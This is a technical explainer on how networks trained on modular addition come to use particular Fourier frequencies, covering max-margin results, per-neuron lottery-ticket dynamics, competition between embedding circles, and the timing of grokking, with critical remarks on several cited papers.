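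A network can satisfy the first-order conditions without reaching the maximum margin. For example, the best eight-neuron network at p = 71 still satisfies them after hundreds of neurons with all-zero weights are added, because a very small change to a zero neuron has almost no effect on the logits. But the enlarged network has only eight active neurons for 35 frequencies, so its margin must be below the maximum. For infinitely wide networks, however, Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent can find the global optimum under certain smoothness conditions.

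The optimiser and the penalty can also change which margin is relevant. AdamW, a common optimiser in these experiments, has been linked to the margin measured under a limit on the largest individual weight. With an ordinary L2 penalty, the full set of frequencies no longer gives squaring neurons the largest margin. At p = 23, suppose every frequency in use has the same number of neurons, all of equal length. Using only frequencies 1, 5 and 8 instead of all eleven lets each neuron be 1.9 times as long for the same sum of squares, which makes its output seven times as large. The margin is then about 18% larger than with the full set. The prediction that every frequency appears therefore depends on matching the norm to the degree of the network.

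The theorem also assumes a wide hidden layer. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* describes a single neuron that can fail to settle on one frequency, but notes that a width of one is far below what the theorem requires. Even at sufficient width, the theorem doesn't cover networks with trainable embeddings or attention, which usually keep only a few frequencies.

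### Other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine by a rule that can always be undone. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar theorem for certain other groups, with representations in place of frequencies. For permutations of five objects, a network with at least 1,190 squaring neurons reaches the largest margin only if each neuron uses a single representation and every representation except the constant one is present. When they trained a network with 2,000 neurons and an L2,3 penalty on this task, its margin approached the predicted value. Higher-dimensional representations had more neurons, as in their construction.

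By contrast, the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained never learned the largest representation, so the task alone doesn't determine which representations a network uses.

For some groups, the network with the largest margin may need only a subset of the representations. Representations of different sizes can contribute different amounts to the margin, and the proof that all of them are used works only if some suitable weighting of the wrong answers makes these contributions equal. Morwani and colleagues confirm that such a weighting exists for permutations of up to five objects. If none exists, each neuron still uses one representation, but some representations can be missing, and only some of the wrong answers tie for the second-highest score. This can't happen in addition modulo an odd prime, because renumbering the tokens can turn any frequency into any other.

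## How does a single neuron settle on one frequency?

Morwani and colleagues prove that the best neuron has a single frequency. A new neuron contains every frequency in some amount, because its starting weights are random. He and colleagues explain how training gets from this mix to a single frequency by what they call a lottery-ticket mechanism. The frequencies in a neuron grow at the same time, and small early differences between them become large, so the starting weights largely decide which frequency dominates.

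### Three equations for each frequency

The analysis covers networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer of squaring neurons, trained on all p² pairs. Both tokens share input weights, so each neuron has one list θ of p input weights and one list of p output weights. At a given frequency, the input weights contain a wave of size α and phase φ, and the output weights contain one of size β and phase ψ. In a trained neuron ψ = 2φ, so D = 2φ − ψ measures the phase misalignment. The starting values of α, β and D are called the frequency's lottery ticket.

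As in Kunin et al.'s analysis, the starting weights have to be small so that the neurons evolve independently. All logits are then close to zero, so every answer gets a probability of about 1/p. He et al. show that lowering the loss at this stage amounts to raising the average gap, the quantity Morwani et al. start their proof from.

The frequencies within a neuron separate for a different reason. The update to the output weight of answer j adds up the neuron's squared input over all pairs with a + b = j. Apart from a constant that is the same for every j, this sum is

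2 Σₐ θ[a] θ[j−a].

If we write θ as a sum of waves, the products of waves with different frequencies cancel out over a. The product of a wave with itself leaves pα² cos(2πkj/p + 2φ). Frequency k in the input weights therefore pushes only on frequency k in the output weights, and it pushes them towards the phase 2φ. A similar sum gives the update to the input weights. Together, they lead to three approximate equations for each frequency:

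dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The main text of the paper has a minus sign between the two terms in the last bracket, but the derivation in its appendix gives a plus.)

In the first two equations, each layer's wave grows faster when the waves are larger and better aligned. If D is more than a quarter turn, cos D is negative and both waves shrink at first. In the third equation, D moves towards zero by the shorter way around the circle, and it moves faster when the waves are large. A misalignment of exactly half a turn would persist, but any small deviation from it grows.

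Alignment and growth therefore reinforce each other. In these equations, the product α²β sin D stays constant, so sin D shrinks as the weights grow. If α and β start equal, sin D has fallen to a tenth of its starting value by the time β has grown 1.8-fold. A neuron's phases can therefore line up while its weights are still small.

None of the three equations contains the size of any other frequency, so the frequencies compete only in that one of them gets large first.

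### A race between two frequencies

Suppose a frequency starts with D = 0 and α = β = κ. D then stays at zero. The quantities α² and 2β² both grow at the rate 4pα²β, so their difference stays at its starting value of −κ². Substituting α² = 2β² − κ² into the second equation gives

dβ/dt = p(2β² − κ²).

The growth rate rises with the square of β, which makes the growth faster than exponential. In this equation β becomes infinite at a finite time,

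ln(1 + √2) / (√2 pκ) ≈ 0.62/(pκ).

A competing frequency that is also aligned, but whose two waves start 10% smaller, follows the same curve at nine tenths of the speed. It would diverge at a time of about 0.69/(pκ). The table gives β for both frequencies in units of κ, with time in units of 1/(pκ).

| Time | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.65 | 1.38 | 1.2 |
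| 0.50 | 4.10 | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| 0.60 | 21.5 | 5.43 | 4.0 |
| 0.62 | 155 | 6.92 | 22 |

The two frequencies stay close for most of the competition. When the leading one pulls far ahead, the other's output wave has grown only about 8-fold and its input wave about 11-fold.

Misalignment delays a frequency in a similar way. Solving the three equations numerically for α = β = κ gives these run-away times, again in units of 1/(pκ):

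| Starting misalignment | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-away time | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.23 |

A misalignment of 60° delays a frequency less than starting 10% smaller does. Beyond 90° the delay grows quickly, because the frequency has to shrink before it can grow. He et al. prove that the shrinking and regrowth are symmetric, so a frequency that starts at 120° returns to its original size exactly when its misalignment reaches 60°, and from then on it behaves like one that started at 60°.

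In an ordinary random start, the waves' sizes usually differ by much more than 10%. If the starting weights are independent and Gaussian, the standard deviation of a wave's size is about half its mean. So I expect a neuron to settle on the frequency with the largest wave among those that aren't badly misaligned.

Real weights don't become infinite. The equations assume that the network still gives all answers nearly equal probability, so they fail once the logits are no longer small. For 512 neurons that each start with a single wave of size κ = 0.02, He and colleagues' formula bounds the spread of the logits at about 0.03. This bound is cubic in the weights, so it rises to about 33 if all weights grow tenfold. In the last row of the first table, α²β for the leading frequency has grown more than 7 million-fold, so the equations would hold that long only if the starting weights were tiny.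 With ordinary starting weights, the equations explain which frequency gets ahead better than they explain why the others end up close to zero.

### What the corollary proves

He and colleagues' formal result, Corollary 6.1, covers neurons in which every frequency starts with the same size, α = β = κ, and random phases. The frequency with the smallest starting misalignment then wins. (The main text defines misalignment as the larger of D and 2π − D, but it evidently means the smaller, which the proof uses.)

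Let t be the first time at which every other frequency's β is at most ε times the winner's. With probability at least 1 − p^(−c), up to logarithmic factors, t is at most a constant times

π² / (κp^(2c+3)) + [(c+1) log p + log(1/(1−ε))] / (pκ[1 − 2c²π²(log p / p)²]).

The constant c sets how certain the result is, and a larger c gives a longer time. For large p, the first term is negligible and the bound is roughly log p/(pκ).

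The proof first shows that a frequency starting with less misalignment has the larger β at every later time, so it is enough to compare the winner with the runner-up. Their sizes start equal, and the ratio of the winner's size to the runner-up's begins to rise because the winner's cosine is slightly larger. The ratio then grows faster as it increases, since its logarithm grows at a rate at least proportional to the ratio minus 1.

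The bound on the time is loose. In the three equations, the winner grows without limit before a time of about 0.75/(pκ) if its misalignment starts below 90°. The ratio must pass every threshold before then, so the bound doesn't need a factor of log p.

But starting all frequencies at the same size also keeps the winner and runner-up close together for longer. At p = 23, the smallest two of the 11 misalignments are 15° and 30° on average. With those values, the runner-up has grown more than 50-fold by the time the winner runs away. At p = 113, the averages are about 3° and 6°, and the runner-up has grown more than 1,000-fold. The corollary therefore needs extremely small starting weights at large p.

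In their follow-up on group composition, He and colleagues treat the opposite case, in which all phases start aligned and the sizes differ. The frequency with the largest starting size wins. The bound on the time this takes contains the logarithm of 1/(r − 1), where r is the ratio of the winner's starting size to the runner-up's, so winning takes longer when the lead is narrow.

Neither result covers the case where starting sizes and phases both vary. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives the general rule for nearly the same equations, but with separate weights for the two tokens. Each frequency has a run-away time that depends on its own starting values, and the frequency with the shortest time dominates.

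### The original lottery ticket hypothesis

The name comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2019). Frankle and Carbin trained networks, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained again. The smaller networks often did as well as the full ones, but they did worse if the remaining weights got new random starting values instead. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a large network contains a few subnetworks that happened to start well, which they called winning tickets.

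In both accounts, what a network learns depends on luck in its starting weights. But Frankle and Carbin's tickets are subsets of a network's weights, while a frequency involves all of a neuron's weights. The neuron account also involves no pruning or retraining, and each neuron has its own winner rather than one for the whole network.

Losing frequencies also differ from Frankle and Carbin's randomly restarted subnetworks, which learn less well on their own. A losing frequency would do fine on its own, because its growth never depended on the others. Experiments by He and colleagues support this: they started each neuron with a single randomly chosen frequency, and training kept it.

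### The experiments at p = 23

He et al. tracked every frequency in one squaring neuron from a small random start. The frequency that came to dominate began with a fairly large wave and a misalignment close to zero. Its wave then grew rapidly while the others grew slowly. Each frequency's misalignment moved steadily to zero without overshooting, and generally reached it sooner if it had started closer.

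They also systematically varied a frequency's starting size and misalignment, then measured its size after 10,000 steps. A larger starting size and a smaller misalignment each led to a larger final size, as the equations predict. The direction of the misalignment did not affect the results.

Squaring neurons are awkward to train because the same runaway growth that occurs within a neuron also occurs between neurons. A few neurons with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output, so the others hardly develop. He and colleagues say that normalising the gradient reduces the problem, but they used ReLU neurons for their main experiments.

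The theory for squaring neurons still seems relevant to ReLU networks. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the contributions from x cancel when the neurons' phases are evenly spread. He and colleagues took a trained ReLU network and replaced the ReLU with other functions, without any further training:

| Function after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU, \|x\|, x², x⁴, x⁸ or eˣ | 100% |
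| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

Random guessing gives 4.3% accuracy at p = 23. The network works when its activation function has an even part, meaning a part that is the same for x and −x, and fails otherwise. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports a similar pattern for networks trained with different activation functions at p = 113. Squaring and ReLU generalised well with suitable weight decay, while tanh, which has no even part, generalised poorly.

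### Leakage into multiples of the winner

A squaring neuron that starts with one frequency keeps only that frequency during the early stage. A ReLU neuron also develops small components at multiples of its starting frequency. He and colleagues started one ReLU neuron on frequency 1, and after 30,000 steps it had small components at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights and at 2 and 3 in its output weights.

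The leakage follows from the shape of the ReLU. For an aligned neuron at frequency k and a large modulus, the update to the output weights has the shape of |cos(πkj/p + φ)|, which contains every multiple of k. The update to the input weights has the shape of |sin x| cos x, with x = 2πkj/p + φ, which contains only odd multiples. (The paper's Proposition 6.3 assigns the rule about odd multiples to the output weights, but its own derivation and experiments give it to the input weights.)

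These are the strengths of the updates at each multiple, relative to the update at k itself:

| Frequency | Input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2k | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3k | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 4k | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5k | 0.14 | 0.03 |

At higher multiples of the winning frequency k, the strength of the update falls roughly with the square of the multiple. The update at 3k in the input weights is surprisingly strong, but the multiples begin at zero, so the winning frequency starts out larger.

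This pattern fits the stray input power that Morwani and colleagues found in ReLU neurons. It also fits the doubled frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues found in the logits, since doubled frequencies appear in the output weights but not the input weights.

### What weight decay changes

These results are all for training on the full addition table. He and colleagues also trained a network on 75% of the pairs at p = 23, with a weight decay of 2. In that case the updates no longer separate neatly by frequency, because the cancellation is incomplete when pairs are missing.

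The network first memorised its training data. By step 2,200, a main frequency was already visible in the neurons, along with noise at other frequencies. Test accuracy was about 70%, almost entirely because the network gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). It got a test pair right if the mirrored pair was in the training data, and failed on the others.

After that, the main frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the rest, and the test loss fell sharply. At around step 10,000 the training loss was close to zero, so weight decay began to affect the weights more than the training loss did. The weights started to shrink, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. In this run, competition between frequencies had mostly determined which ones would remain before the network generalised, and weight decay removed the others afterwards.

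*Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives weight decay a second role, as a threshold that a neuron must pass to grow at all. With a decay of strength λ, every wave shrinks at the rate λ in addition to its usual growth. A change of variables turns the new equations into the old ones with a clock that slows down,

s = (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

However long training lasts, s never reaches 1/λ, so a frequency runs away only if its run-away time without decay is less than 1/λ. In the aligned example above, this requires λ to be below about 1.6pκ. All frequencies in a neuron share the same s, so decay doesn't change their order. It only determines whether the fastest frequency runs away or the whole neuron shrinks toward zero.

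The paper's experiments are consistent with this. The networks had 2,000 neurons with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and trained on 80% of the pairs at p = 113, with random answers for a tenth of the training pairs. In the run examined most closely, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were highly concentrated on one frequency. The amount of decay also changed what the network learned:

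| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Memorised all training pairs, failed on test pairs |
| 0.0001 | Nearly perfect on training and test pairs |
| 0.0005 | Generalised and forgot the wrong answers |
| 0.001 | Did not converge |

### Deriving the waves from the data

He et al. start by writing the weights as waves, which they already know are useful for this task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead derives the waves from the training data.

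For each value x of the first token, we can make a table of how often each second token y occurs with each answer z. In modular addition the answer is always y + x, so the table for x describes a shift by x places. When the weights are small, these tables determine the main part of each update.

Shifting by x places and then by x′ gives the same result as shifting in the opposite order. The shift matrices therefore commute and share a set of eigenvectors, patterns that each matrix only multiplies by a number. These eigenvectors are the Fourier waves, because a shifted wave is the same wave with a different phase. If we write the weights in terms of these waves, the equations separate into one set per frequency.

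The derivation requires every answer to be equally likely given only one of the two tokens. This holds exactly for the full addition table, and it removes the terms that depend on the activation function's slope at zero. The remaining terms depend on its curvature at zero. Tanh has no curvature there, which helps explain why it does badly. For partial and noisy training data, the paper estimates the error from sampling. The approximate updates pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

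The paper also tests whether the simplified equations predict the winning frequencies, by training 50 GELU neurons on the full table at p = 7 and running the equations from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations correctly predicted it for 93% of those. This is well above chance, but the test is small, with only about 25 neurons and three possible frequencies.

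The same method also applies to bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. The tables for this task also commute, but their shared eigenvectors are patterns of +1 and −1 called the Hadamard basis. The method therefore predicts that neurons will concentrate on single patterns from this basis, and neurons in the trained networks did. This is better evidence for the method than modular addition, where researchers already knew which waves to expect.

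### Neurons that learn other groups

A follow-up by He and colleagues extends the single-neuron result to any finite group, with representations in place of frequencies. Each neuron's weight vectors keep a fixed length during this stage, so they can only change direction. This prevents the runaway growth and forces the other representations to shrink as the winning one grows.

They prove that a neuron with random starting weights ends on a single representation, paired with its complex conjugate, with probability 1. While the logits are small, training increases an energy function of the neuron's weights. For modular addition, this energy is the same sum of triple products as in Kunin and colleagues' utility. Any resting point that mixes several representations either has a direction in which the energy still increases or attracts only a negligible set of starting weights, so a random start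 almost never ends there.

The theorem is proved only for a simplified loss, but the real weights stay close to the simplified path for any fixed length of time if the output scale is small enough. The guarantee doesn't carry over to every set-up. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* shows that a lone neuron can get stuck.

In non-commutative groups, some representations consist of matrices, and the neuron's Fourier component is then a matrix too. By the theorem, this matrix shrinks to rank one, meaning its rows are all multiples of a single row. He and colleagues checked this on a group of 21 elements. Each of the 20 neurons they display settled on one representation, and the matrices became close to rank one.

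Higher-dimensional representations have an advantage in this competition. Random initialization gives them more total weight because they have more entries, although a neuron can reach a higher energy on a low-dimensional one. For permutations of four objects, neurons settled on higher-dimensional representations more often, so initial weight mattered more than maximum energy. The networks of Chughtai and colleagues showed no such advantage and never learned the largest representation, but their neurons shared a trainable embedding and so did not start independently.

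### Describing all the neurons at once

Two earlier analyses use a mean-field description, which treats the neurons collectively in the limit of infinitely many. He et al. compare their own results with both.

Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, used a modified squared-error loss that ignores the constant part of the output. It splits into a separate term for each output frequency. Each term depends on the weights only through sums over all neurons, in which a neuron contributes the product of two input components and one output component. Write ρ for such a sum. By a heuristic argument for a very wide network with symmetric Gaussian starting weights, Tian found

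dρ/dt = 2ζ(target − ρ),

where ζ stays of roughly constant size during training. The target is 1 if all three components have the same frequency and 0 if they don't. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-Based Training*, put this kind of result on a rigorous footing by treating the neurons as a continuous distribution, with a symmetry constraint.

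These equations predict the behavior of the whole layer, but not which frequency a given neuron will end up with. The mixed sums go to zero if every neuron has a single frequency, but also if positive and negative contributions from different neurons cancel. The neuron-level equations distinguish between these two cases for the early part of training.

Both descriptions imply that the layer as a whole covers every frequency. The mean-field sums reach the same target at each frequency, and neurons that settle on frequencies independently will cover them all if there are enough neurons. A sparse solution therefore needs something that links the neurons' frequencies, such as a shared embedding in which the circles compete.

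## Which frequencies survive early training, and can the winners be predicted?

Ding and colleagues carried out the main study of how circles in a shared embedding compete. Circles that start out larger survive more often, and changing a circle's starting size changes its chance of surviving. But starting size doesn't fully determine which circles survive, and the one published attempt to predict which individual circles do may be no better than guessing that none do.

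### The networks

Ding and colleagues mostly studied addition modulo 59, which has 29 frequencies. Each token has a learned vector of 128 numbers. The network joins the two tokens' vectors end to end and passes the result through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Every weight starts as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They trained each network for 30,000 steps on 80% of the pairs, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01. The weight decay of 0.5 is strong enough to make the networks generalise quickly.

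Ding and colleagues compare the circles to species that compete for limited resources, where the three to five circles that remain at the end of training are the "fittest".

All 29 circles are usable at the start, including those that die in ordinary training, even though the embedding is random. To read a perfect circle from the embedding, a later layer needs one weighted sum of the 128 numbers that equals the cosine for every token, and another that equals the sine. Each sum has 128 free weights and only 59 conditions, one per token, so a solution almost always exists. When Ding and colleagues froze random embeddings and trained only the later layers, the test loss was much lower with more than 59 dimensions than with slightly fewer.

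### Starting size and survival

The circles also start at similar sizes. The starting waves in a single neuron with one-hot inputs vary widely in size, but a circle's signal sums 128 columns of the embedding, which averages out much of the randomness. For these starting weights, the standard deviation of the signal is about 9% of its mean. The largest of the 29 signals is typically about 19% above the mean, and the smallest about 17% below it.

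To find out whether these small differences matter, Ding and colleagues took 10 random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with different random weights in the later layers and different training data. A frequency's survival rate is the share of the 50 runs in which it survived. Across the 10 embeddings, the correlation between a frequency's starting signal and its survival rate was 0.85.

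Starting signal correlates more strongly with a circle's survival rate than with its outcome in a single run. If four of 29 circles survive, the outcome for one circle, counted as 1 or 0, has a standard deviation of about 0.345. Suppose the survival rates had a standard deviation of 0.15. A correlation of 0.85 with survival rate would then correspond to a correlation of 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.345, or about 0.37, with individual outcomes. Starting signal would still be useful for prediction, but many circles with large starting signals would not survive.

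Runs with the same starting embedding also kept different frequencies, so the later layers or the choice of training pairs must also affect which ones survive.

### Early growth as a second predictor

Ding and colleagues also measured how much each signal changed during the first four steps of training. They call this change the initial gradient, though it includes the effect of weight decay as well as that of the loss. The decay is so strong that nearly all the signals shrink at this stage. Circles whose signals shrank less were more likely to survive, and those that also started with a large signal did best.

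The second measure adds information that the first lacks. With these settings, weight decay alone removes about 1% of every signal per step, so if only decay were at work, the largest circles would shrink the most in absolute terms. When a large circle shrinks slowly, the loss gradient must be counteracting some of the decay, by an amount that depends on the random weights in the later layers. This may partly explain why the same embedding leads to different surviving frequencies.

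A third candidate, which Ding and colleagues call circularity, measures how closely the tokens resemble a circle at a given frequency before training. The results for it were inconclusive.

### What does 83.8% accuracy mean?

Ding and colleagues then used the starting signal and initial gradient to classify circles as survivors or losers. They used a linear support vector machine, which finds the straight line that best separates the two groups when each circle is plotted by these two measurements. It classified 83.8% of the circles correctly.

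That sounds high, but most circles die, so one can be right most of the time by predicting death for every circle:

| Survivors out of 29 | Accuracy of always predicting death |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89.7% |
| 4 | 86.2% |
| 5 | 82.8% |

Ding and colleagues don't report the mix of survivors and losers in the classifier's data. If it was the natural mix, the classifier's 83.8% accuracy is about the same as this rule's, and possibly worse. If they used equal numbers of each, guessing would give 50%, and the two measurements would be strong predictors.

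Even the favourable reading leaves a lot of uncertainty about which circles survive in any one network. If the classifier correctly identifies 83.8% of both survivors and losers, then in a network with four survivors and 25 losers it would flag about 3.4 survivors and 4.1 losers, so fewer than half of the flagged circles would survive. A more informative test would take the four highest-scoring circles in each new network and count how many survive. Four random picks would include 0.55 survivors on average.

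### Changing a circle's starting size

To test whether a large starting signal helps a frequency survive or is only correlated with survival, Ding and colleagues changed the signals directly. They took the Fourier transform of a random embedding, scaled the component at one frequency up or down, transformed it back and trained the network as usual. The frequency almost always survived when its signal started far above the average of the others, and rarely did when it started far below. Only the size of that one component had changed, so this is good evidence that starting size affects survival.

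Another experiment started with embeddings that had two dominant frequencies, chosen at random. The first had signal s and the second rs, with r between 0 and 1. All the other frequencies started at 0.000001. The larger of the two dominant frequencies always survived, and the smaller survived more often as r increased.

Sometimes, however, a frequency that started with almost zero magnitude grew into one of the final circles, even though a much larger one was available. This conflicts with the simple picture in which the largest circles always survive, and Ding and colleagues do not explain it.

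### Starting with one or two circles

They also removed circles completely. They first trained a network from a normal random embedding and noted which two frequencies had the largest signals at the end. Then they deleted all but one or two frequencies from the same starting embedding and trained again.

| Frequencies left in the starting embedding | Result |
|---|---|
| The strongest from the first run | Deleted frequencies returned, and four circles remained at the end |
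| The two strongest from the first run | Two circles were enough, with a loss of about 0.0000001 |
| One chosen at random | The network struggled, and at least three circles remained at the end |
| Two chosen at random | The network struggled, and at least three circles remained at the end |

With the two strongest frequencies, the network reached a low test loss sooner than with the full embedding. In the other three cases, the test loss repeatedly spiked and fell again. No experiment produced a network that ended with a single circle.

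When Ding and colleagues removed circles from a network after normal training, one remaining circle couldn't do the task, two still left a high loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. Two were not enough because the later layers had learned to rely on all the network's circles, whereas a network that starts with two can adapt its other weights to them.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the choice of circles isn't arbitrary. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show that the two strongest frequencies won because of their starting signals. They had already succeeded together in a run from the same embedding, so they may just be a good pair. At p = 59, equal cosines at frequencies 1 and 7 put the right answer about 0.27 ahead of the highest-scoring wrong answer, compared with 0.028 for frequencies 1 and 2. Some random pairs will therefore be much worse than others, however large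 their starting signals. A useful control would be a pair that had won in a different network, renumbered or rescaled to match the random pair's starting signals.

### How can a deleted frequency return?

He and colleagues saw no such returns when they started each neuron on a single frequency, but they restricted both its input and output weights to that frequency. Ding and colleagues restricted only the embedding. Their later layers started out random, so they still contained every frequency and could reintroduce any of them into the embedding.

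AdamW makes this easier because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so even a very small gradient can move a weight by a full step. On the first step, nearly every number in the embedding changes by about 0.01. If the directions of these changes look random, a deleted frequency gets a signal of about 59 × 128 × 0.01², or 0.76, and its circle's radius reaches about 1% of what it would be in a normal random embedding.

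Training also favors further growth of the new circle, because a second frequency widens the right answer's lead much more efficiently than larger weights do. A well-matched pair of frequencies already gives the right answer a wide lead, which may be why no others joined the two strongest.

### Equations from ecology

To describe how the circles affect one another, Ding and colleagues turned to the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

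dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy.

The prey multiply on their own, and the predators die out without food. The xy terms represent encounters, which reduce the prey and feed the predators.

Ding and colleagues replaced the populations with the 29 signals. In their equations, each signal's rate of change depends on all the signals and on the products of every pair, including squares, which gives 29 + 435 = 464 coefficients per circle. The equations fitted the measured rates of change almost perfectly. But when they were used to compute a whole training run from its starting point, small errors built up until the calculation became unstable, which suggests that the equations had too many coefficients for the data.

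A much simpler system worked better. It has no products:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ.

Each circle now has only 30 coefficients. The number Aᵢⱼ gives the effect of circle j on circle i, and bᵢ is a constant. Ding and colleagues fitted this system to the first 1,000 steps, and the fit followed the signals closely. They also fitted it with lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. This fit was slightly worse but needed very few of the possible interactions. Some of the remaining coefficients are positive and others negative, which they interpret as collaboration and competition between circles.

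### What a good fit shows

The fit shows that the first 1,000 steps are smooth and have a simple description. It's much weaker evidence about which circles help or harm each other, because different sets of interactions can produce the same curves.

Suppose two signals x and y both equal e^(−0.01t). The equation dx/dt = −0.01x fits x perfectly and means that x decays on its own. But dx/dt = −0.01y fits just as well and would suggest that y suppresses x. Any weighted average of the two equations also fits. In the real networks, about two dozen signals decay together, so regression has little information to separate their effects. Lasso picks a set with few interactions, which may not be the true set.

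Weight decay could produce much of this pattern without any interaction between circles. With the settings above, a circle that gets no support from the loss follows dx/dt ≈ −0.01x, with t measured in training steps. This equation is already linear and involves no other circle.

The linear system also can't explain why larger circles tend to win. If its solutions converge, they converge to x = −A⁻¹b, which doesn't depend on the starting signals. A and b then determine the winners, but Ding and colleagues fit both to a run after it has happened. In a standard Lotka–Volterra system, the starting populations can decide which species survives, but a species with a population of exactly zero can never return. Some circles did return in the experiments, which the linear system allows through the constant bᵢ.

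Ding and colleagues note that a linear fit is not very surprising if the networks are wide enough. According to neural tangent kernel theory, the weights of a very wide network barely move during training, and the training equations become almost linear. The theory may not apply well here, though, because these hidden layers have only 100 neurons and most of the starting embedding disappears.

An intervention could test the fitted interactions. If A₃₇ is negative, raising the starting signal of frequency 7 in new runs should slow the growth of frequency 3. The experiments that enlarged or shrank one frequency are close to this test, but Ding and colleagues report only how often the altered frequency survived, not what happened to the others.

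### When do the survivors separate?

In these networks, most of the selection happens early. In a run of 30,000 steps, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding peaks around step 100 and is close to zero after step 1,000. By step 1,000, weight decay alone would have reduced a signal that the gradient did not maintain to about 0.004% of its starting value.

The loss can still affect the circles after step 1,000, even though its gradients are small. Weight decay shrinks the surviving circles too, so they can keep their size only if the loss keeps replacing what they lose. AdamW rescales gradients, so even tiny ones can do this.

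Selection takes much longer in a transformer that groks. Nanda and colleagues followed it in their main network with three measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the constant term and the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the network learns to solve the task with those frequencies.
- Excluded loss is the training loss after removing the key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on them.
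- The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the weights are spread over the frequencies. It is zero if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few have nearly everything.

These measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network isn't yet using the key frequencies |
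| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while test loss stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly and the Gini coefficients rise sharply |

The network therefore starts using its final frequencies thousands of epochs before test accuracy rises, but most of the removal of other frequencies happens around the time of the rise. In four more networks with different seeds, memorisation also ended at about epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied.

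Restricted and excluded loss depend on a list of key frequencies taken from the finished network, so they show when the eventual winners came into use, but not whether an observer could have identified them at the time. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need the list. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the highest loss, and it gave broadly similar curves.

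### Following individual circles

575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* shows in more detail when the winning frequencies become stronger than the rest. It includes weights saved every 100 epochs from a similar transformer, trained on 30% of the pairs with p = 113. The network fitted its training data by epoch 136, and its test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. It ended with four main frequencies. The table gives each one's share of the embedding's variation, which would be 1.8% if all 56 frequencies were equally strong.

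| Frequency | Share at epoch 1,000 | Share when test accuracy rises | Final share | Clean circle by epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 4,100 |
| 21 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 8,400 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 9,600 |
| 26 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10,300 |

The last column gives the epoch at which a frequency accounted for more than 90% of the variation in its own plane. In a random embedding, a frequency accounts for about 50%.

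Frequency 34 was well ahead by epoch 1,000, but the other three were only slightly above an even share. At the end, 21 and 44 had larger shares than 34. An early lead may therefore help predict which circles survive, but not which becomes the largest.

The choice wasn't final when test accuracy rose, either. Frequency 25 reached 7% at epoch 12,000 and then shrank below the level of an active frequency. Frequency 6 reached 2.8% by epoch 9,000 but fell to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. The shares hardly changed over the remaining 25,000 epochs.

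When test accuracy rose, the four winning frequencies accounted for 54% of the embedding's variation and the other 52 for the remaining 46%. Weight decay alone would have made those 52 negligible long before, since it removes about 0.2% of each signal per epoch in this run. Something in the loss must have sustained them, most likely because the network was still using them to memorise its training pairs. This may also help explain why selection is much faster in the networks of Ding and colleagues, which train on 80% of the pairs and have five times as much decay per step.

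Other measurements show the waves forming before test accuracy rises. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks how closely a network's internal representation matches Fourier waves. The score, averaged over five seeds, rose from 0.115 to about 0.25 while the network was fitting its training data. It kept rising until the network grokked, at step 14,260 on average, and then levelled off. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026), the spectrum of a transformer's embedding at p = 197 starts diffuse and gradually concentrates on a few frequencies. That network generalised between about steps 15,000 and 20,000.

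The computation also becomes concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay. Sager and colleagues compared the sizes of the neurons' outgoing weights in the first layer of their networks at p = 31. Their measure equals 1 if all neurons have equally large outgoing weights. Across five seeds, it was 0.997 when the network first fitted its training data and had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 when test accuracy reached 95%. It changed by at most 0.05 afterwards.

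### How far can one predict the winners?

Predictions are more successful for single neurons than for whole networks. The simplified equations in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* had a 93% success rate for neurons with one-hot inputs, whose frequencies could grow almost independently. The paper doesn't claim that its approximation holds throughout training. With a shared embedding, many neurons affect one another, so one would have to predict their combined result.

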